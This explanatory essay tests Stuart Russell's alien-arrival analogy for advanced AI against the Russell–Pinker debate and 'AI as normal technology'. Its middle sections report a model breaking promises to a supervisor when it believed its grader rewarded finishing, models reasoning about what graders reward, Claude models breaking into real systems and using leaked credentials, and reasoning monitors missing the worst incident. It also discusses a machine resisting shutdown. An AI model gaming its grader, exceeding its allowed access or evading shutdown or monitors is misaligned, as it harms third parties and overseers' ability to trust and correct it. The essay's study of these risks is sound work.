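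So "out of office" no longer describes the response to AI. Governments have appointed committees and set deadlines, and some of the people building the technology are asking for it to slow down. So far, though, the response has mostly consisted of tests, promises and proposals. Britain hopes that G20 leaders will sign the Manchester Compact in November 2027, but Lifland and colleagues expect full automation of AI research that same year, barring a deliberate slowdown. Burnham said that waiting for the summit would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

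## How building AI differs from an announced alien arrival

Russell conceded the main weakness of the alien analogy when he first used it. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that AI, unlike aliens, is something "over which we have some say". The email in his analogy describes visitors whom people can neither invite nor turn away. This scenario differs from the development of AI in at least six other ways. Some of these differences make preparation less urgent, some make it more urgent, and several do both.

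### A certain arrival

The aliens write in their email that they "shall arrive" in thirty to fifty years. Nobody can promise that superintelligent AI will arrive, and thirty to fifty years was not Russell's own forecast for it. The economist Robin Hanson, in his 2020 review *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes him as expecting it in about eighty years, later than a typical AI researcher would. Russell said much the same to the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast about whether AI threatens humanity. He said that most experts expected superintelligent AI around the middle of the century, but that he would be reasonably confident only about the end of it.

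Others doubt the announcement itself. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says people around him have kept saying AGI is two years away ever since he began studying the subject in 2017.

A 50% chance that the aliens never come halves the expected benefit of preparing for them, but that would matter only if preparing for a certain arrival were barely worthwhile. Uncertainty about the arrival date is a reason to start preparing sooner.

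Pinker objects that people who worry about extinction multiply a tiny chance by an almost infinite loss. By that reasoning, he says, society should also take steps against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed such gerbils, someone should ask whether that was a good idea. Pinker is right about the reasoning, but Russell's case doesn't depend on it, because companies are paying to develop advanced AI and surveys of researchers give even odds of human-level AI within decades.

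The chance of disaster after the arrival is a separate question, and Russell and Pinker disagreed about it less than they seemed to. Russell told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either find a safe design or restrict further development.

### Visitors from outside

An alien fleet would be on its way whatever people did. AI improves because companies choose to train better systems, which is why Hinton insists that people are making these aliens themselves. People can decline to build the most dangerous kind of system, build it more slowly or design it differently. These extra options make the problem easier to solve, but some of them, such as the choice of design, last only until somebody builds the system. Humanity's options against a fleet might be much the same ten years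 before the landing as one year before.

Some AI researchers think people will keep control of AI for longer, because "we can always just switch it off". Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would foresee this and take steps to prevent it, since it would fail at its task if it were off. He compares the idea to beating AlphaGo, a champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares. If he is right, people have more control over AI now than they will have later, so they have less time to use that control than the arrival date suggests.

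Lanier disputes that AI is a visitor at all. He argues that it looks like a separate creature only to someone who ignores the people whose work went into it. His main example is translation software, which in 2014 depended on phrases from millions of human translators. Companies had to collect new phrases every day because slang and current events keep changing. He thinks the urgent problem is that nobody pays the translators. His complaint is still reasonable, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. A model trained this way can learn behaviour that no person demonstrated, so its human origins are a poor guide to what it will do.

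### Who gains from the arrival

AI companies, their investors and their customers all expect to gain from AI, whereas nobody on Earth makes money from the aliens' journey. Russell points out that if AI had no benefits, nobody would be building it and there would be no danger to discuss. He was answering Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had suggested that critics of AI were overlooking or opposing benefits such as safer cars and better diagnoses.

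Delaying AI would also delay these benefits. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker mentions the million and a quarter people who die in traffic accidents each year. If better AI could prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean about 600,000 more deaths, whereas nobody would be harmed if the alien fleet came a year late. But self-driving cars don't need superintelligent AI, so limiting only the most powerful systems might do far less harm.

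Competition also makes it hard for people to use the influence they have. Suppose five companies are building superintelligent AI, spaced three months apart. If the leader stops for good, the technology arrives three months later. If the first four stop, it arrives a year later. Preventing it would require all five to stop, and that would take an agreement or a law that covers them all.

Russell and Pinker disagreed about a precedent for this. Russell borrowed an idea from the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares the fossil fuel industry to a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen objective. Russell said that people pointed out the danger a century ago and the industry outwitted them. Pinker explained it more simply, saying that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Pinker's explanation seems better, but it is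 not reassuring about AI, because people like AI too and its makers may not have to pay for all the damage it does.

Russell and Pinker also drew different lessons from nuclear power. Russell blames the industry's decline on its accidents. From 1991 to 2010, it added about a tenth as much capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. Pinker blames the public's fear, which he thinks deprived the world of a good answer to climate change. Either way, one bad accident can ruin an industry's market, so profit also gives AI companies a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when the danger is a disaster so large that the market itself would not survive.

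### Unknown aims

People who imagine meeting aliens often invent the aliens' aims. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) observes that many discussions assume one particular scenario, which reflects the author's hopes and fears. AI developers have more information for predicting an AI's aims, because they choose its training data, its tasks and how it is scored.

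Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, went further. In a passage that Russell quotes, he says that machines won't have self-preservation instincts, jealousy and the like "unless we build these emotions into them". Pinker argues that intelligence and the wish to dominate come together in people because natural selection made them compete for scarce resources and mates, a history that an engineer's product doesn't share. He points out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from letting its battery run down, and that even in nature a bee that stings an intruder dies for the sake of its colony.

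Russell agrees that nobody needs to fear a built-in will to power. But he replies that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to stay switched on, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". The phone is a poor counterexample, since it doesn't plan. The bee example shows only that self-preservation is abandoned when dying serves the objective better.

Pinker also considers the frightening scenarios self-refuting. In one of Russell's, a machine told to cure cancer gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. Pinker says a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent, and that engineers don't design even cars that way, since a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell answered that a thousand goals are no different in principle from one, because together they amount to a single ranking of possible futures.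 He also said that nobody can list everything that ought to affect the ranking. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

If a machine's objective leaves something out, the machine can sacrifice it. Suppose a program divides ten nurses between two hospital wards, and its score counts only recoveries on the first ward. It gets the best score by sending all ten to the first ward, which leaves the second without a nurse even if the program has no ill will towards the patients there.

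According to Russell, LeCun once told him on Facebook that a person would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, which means choosing what people see by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun said Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the incorrect objective. The story supports Russell's claim that capable companies make this mistake. It also supports Pinker, since the company noticed and corrected the mistake.

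Researchers can now test some of these claims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether a model follows its developers' wishes or whatever it believes its grader rewards. The two are usually impossible to tell apart, because developers try to reward what they want. So the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

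The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results for versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
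| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of training meant to make the model more capable, its honesty had come to depend mostly on its estimate of what the grader wanted. LeCun is right that a machine's aims come from the people who build it, but builders can evidently give it an aim without intending to.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might detect that the beliefs were planted. Still, they could measure the tendency partway through training, when the developers could make changes. Nobody could do that with an alien before it landed. Developers can shape a machine's aims but might shape them wrongly, which makes preparation both more worthwhile and more necessary.

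### Already superior

Russell's aliens are far ahead of humanity when they send the email. AI systems are not yet superintelligent, so people can study weaker systems first.

Pinker questions whether the word "superintelligence" means anything definite. He says that in many discussions one could replace it with "magic" and the sentence would read the same. Russell admits that there is no single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees, for example, remember strings of digits better than people do, though few people would think this leaves chimpanzees better off overall.

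Russell explains what a superintelligent machine would be able to do by comparing Go, at which machines already beat everyone, with running a company or an army. A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses between a couple of hundred moves. A person has about 600 muscles and could in principle move each of them ten times a second, or nearly 200 billion movements a year, in a world that is partly hidden and whose rules are partly unknown. AI researchers try to remove restrictions like those of Go one at a time, though Russell's argument doesn't prove that they can remove them all.

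Studying weaker systems helps only if they reveal how later ones will behave. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Each began as a security exercise in which the model had to find a secret on a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

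In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the targets were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

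Pinker had told Russell that people ought to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell replied that Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit. The Claude incidents support Russell, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious, and in these cases the tests themselves caused the harm. But Anthropic then did what Pinker expects of engineers and added tests for this behaviour. In a simulated reconstruction, its newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though the newer models may behave differently on real systems.

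A model is harder to study when it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to choose between its users and its grader, reasoned that it should choose the users because graders would reward that answer. If models recognise tests more often as they improve, researchers will learn less from each new one, which is a reason to do as much of this research as possible now.

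### Landing all at once

The aliens land on a particular day, whereas AI has arrived in a series of versions. The fullest argument that it will keep arriving gradually is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They object to treating AI as a separate species, and use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this doesn't require drastic policies.

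In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to be slow because companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Neither a cleverer model nor one that improved itself would remove such obstacles, because they lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene, so the speed at which models improve matters less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

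This is a better objection than saying that AI will soon stop improving, because it would still hold if AI improved rapidly. It is also harder to test, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. But they make two predictions that could turn out wrong. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

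The Claude incidents count against the claim that harm comes with deployment. They happened in tests Anthropic runs before release, and one involved a model it used only for internal research. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an outside safeguard had failed and that better ones would have worked. They hold that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. Anthropic's account partly supports them. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Such monitors become less reliable as models become more persuasive.

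The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the essay's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay from 2026, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, but METR's recent estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work makes that judgement look too confident.

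To the extent that AI arrives gradually, people can study it and correct mistakes along the way, so it is less important to have everything ready in advance. But there is also no single event, like the sighting of an alien ship, to alarm them, because each version is only somewhat more capable than the last and people get used to it.

### One message to all humanity

Everyone on Earth hears about the aliens from the same email. People hear about AI from many sources that contradict one another, and some of the most alarming warnings come from companies that sell it. People disagree even about how to describe AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) identifies that question as whether AI is normal. Preparing together therefore takes longer, because people first have to agree that there is something to prepare for. But they can compare sources about AI, whereas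 they would have to take the aliens' word for everything.

An undisputed alien message would also draw attention away from other problems, while warnings about AI have to compete with those problems for attention. Pinker thinks the warnings already get too much. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he said that society was misallocating its "worry budget" by letting clever people think about hypothetical machines when they could be working on climate change, pandemics or nuclear war. He added that people have worried about the wrong things before, as in the 1970s, when they feared running out of petroleum, whereas now the problem is that there is too much of it.

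AI safety employs very few of the world's scientists, which weakens the objection. Russell replied that he wasn't asking anyone to stop working on climate change. When biologists invented synthetic biology, he said, they spent a lot of time on how to prevent the creation of new diseases, and he wanted the same for AI.

### The corrected email

An email that fitted AI in December 2026 might read:

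Unlike aliens announcing their arrival, advanced AI is being built by people, at several companies, and it has no arrival date. Some people at these companies expect machines that are better than humans at almost everything within a year or two. Many researchers expect this to take decades, and it may never happen. There will be no single moment of arrival, and people already use early versions. The companies decide how to train these systems, but the systems don't always turn out as intended, and the companies' tests miss some problems. A few systems have broken into other people's computers. AI may also do a great deal of good, and it is making some of the people who build it rich. Any one company could stop building it, but the others would continue. Governments could stop all of them if enough governments agreed.

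This email is less frightening than Russell's and doesn't justify pandemonium. A reader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could respond by asking for better monitoring and rules on how people use AI, while one who agrees with Russell could demand proof that a system is safe before anyone builds it. But "call us when you get here" is an even worse reply to this email than to the original, because early versions are already here and the senders are asking, in effect, whether to continue. The case for preparing early still holds, since it requires only that advanced AI could arrive soon and that we don't know how long preparation will take.

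The corrected email also changes who has to act. Russell's aliens address all of humanity, which can only prepare for them, whereas the companies can change what they are building and governments can require them to. With no landing to wait for, both would have to decide in advance which findings should make them stop, as the space agencies did when they set a threshold for asteroid warnings. Somebody would also have to watch for such findings. The earliest of the Claude incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.
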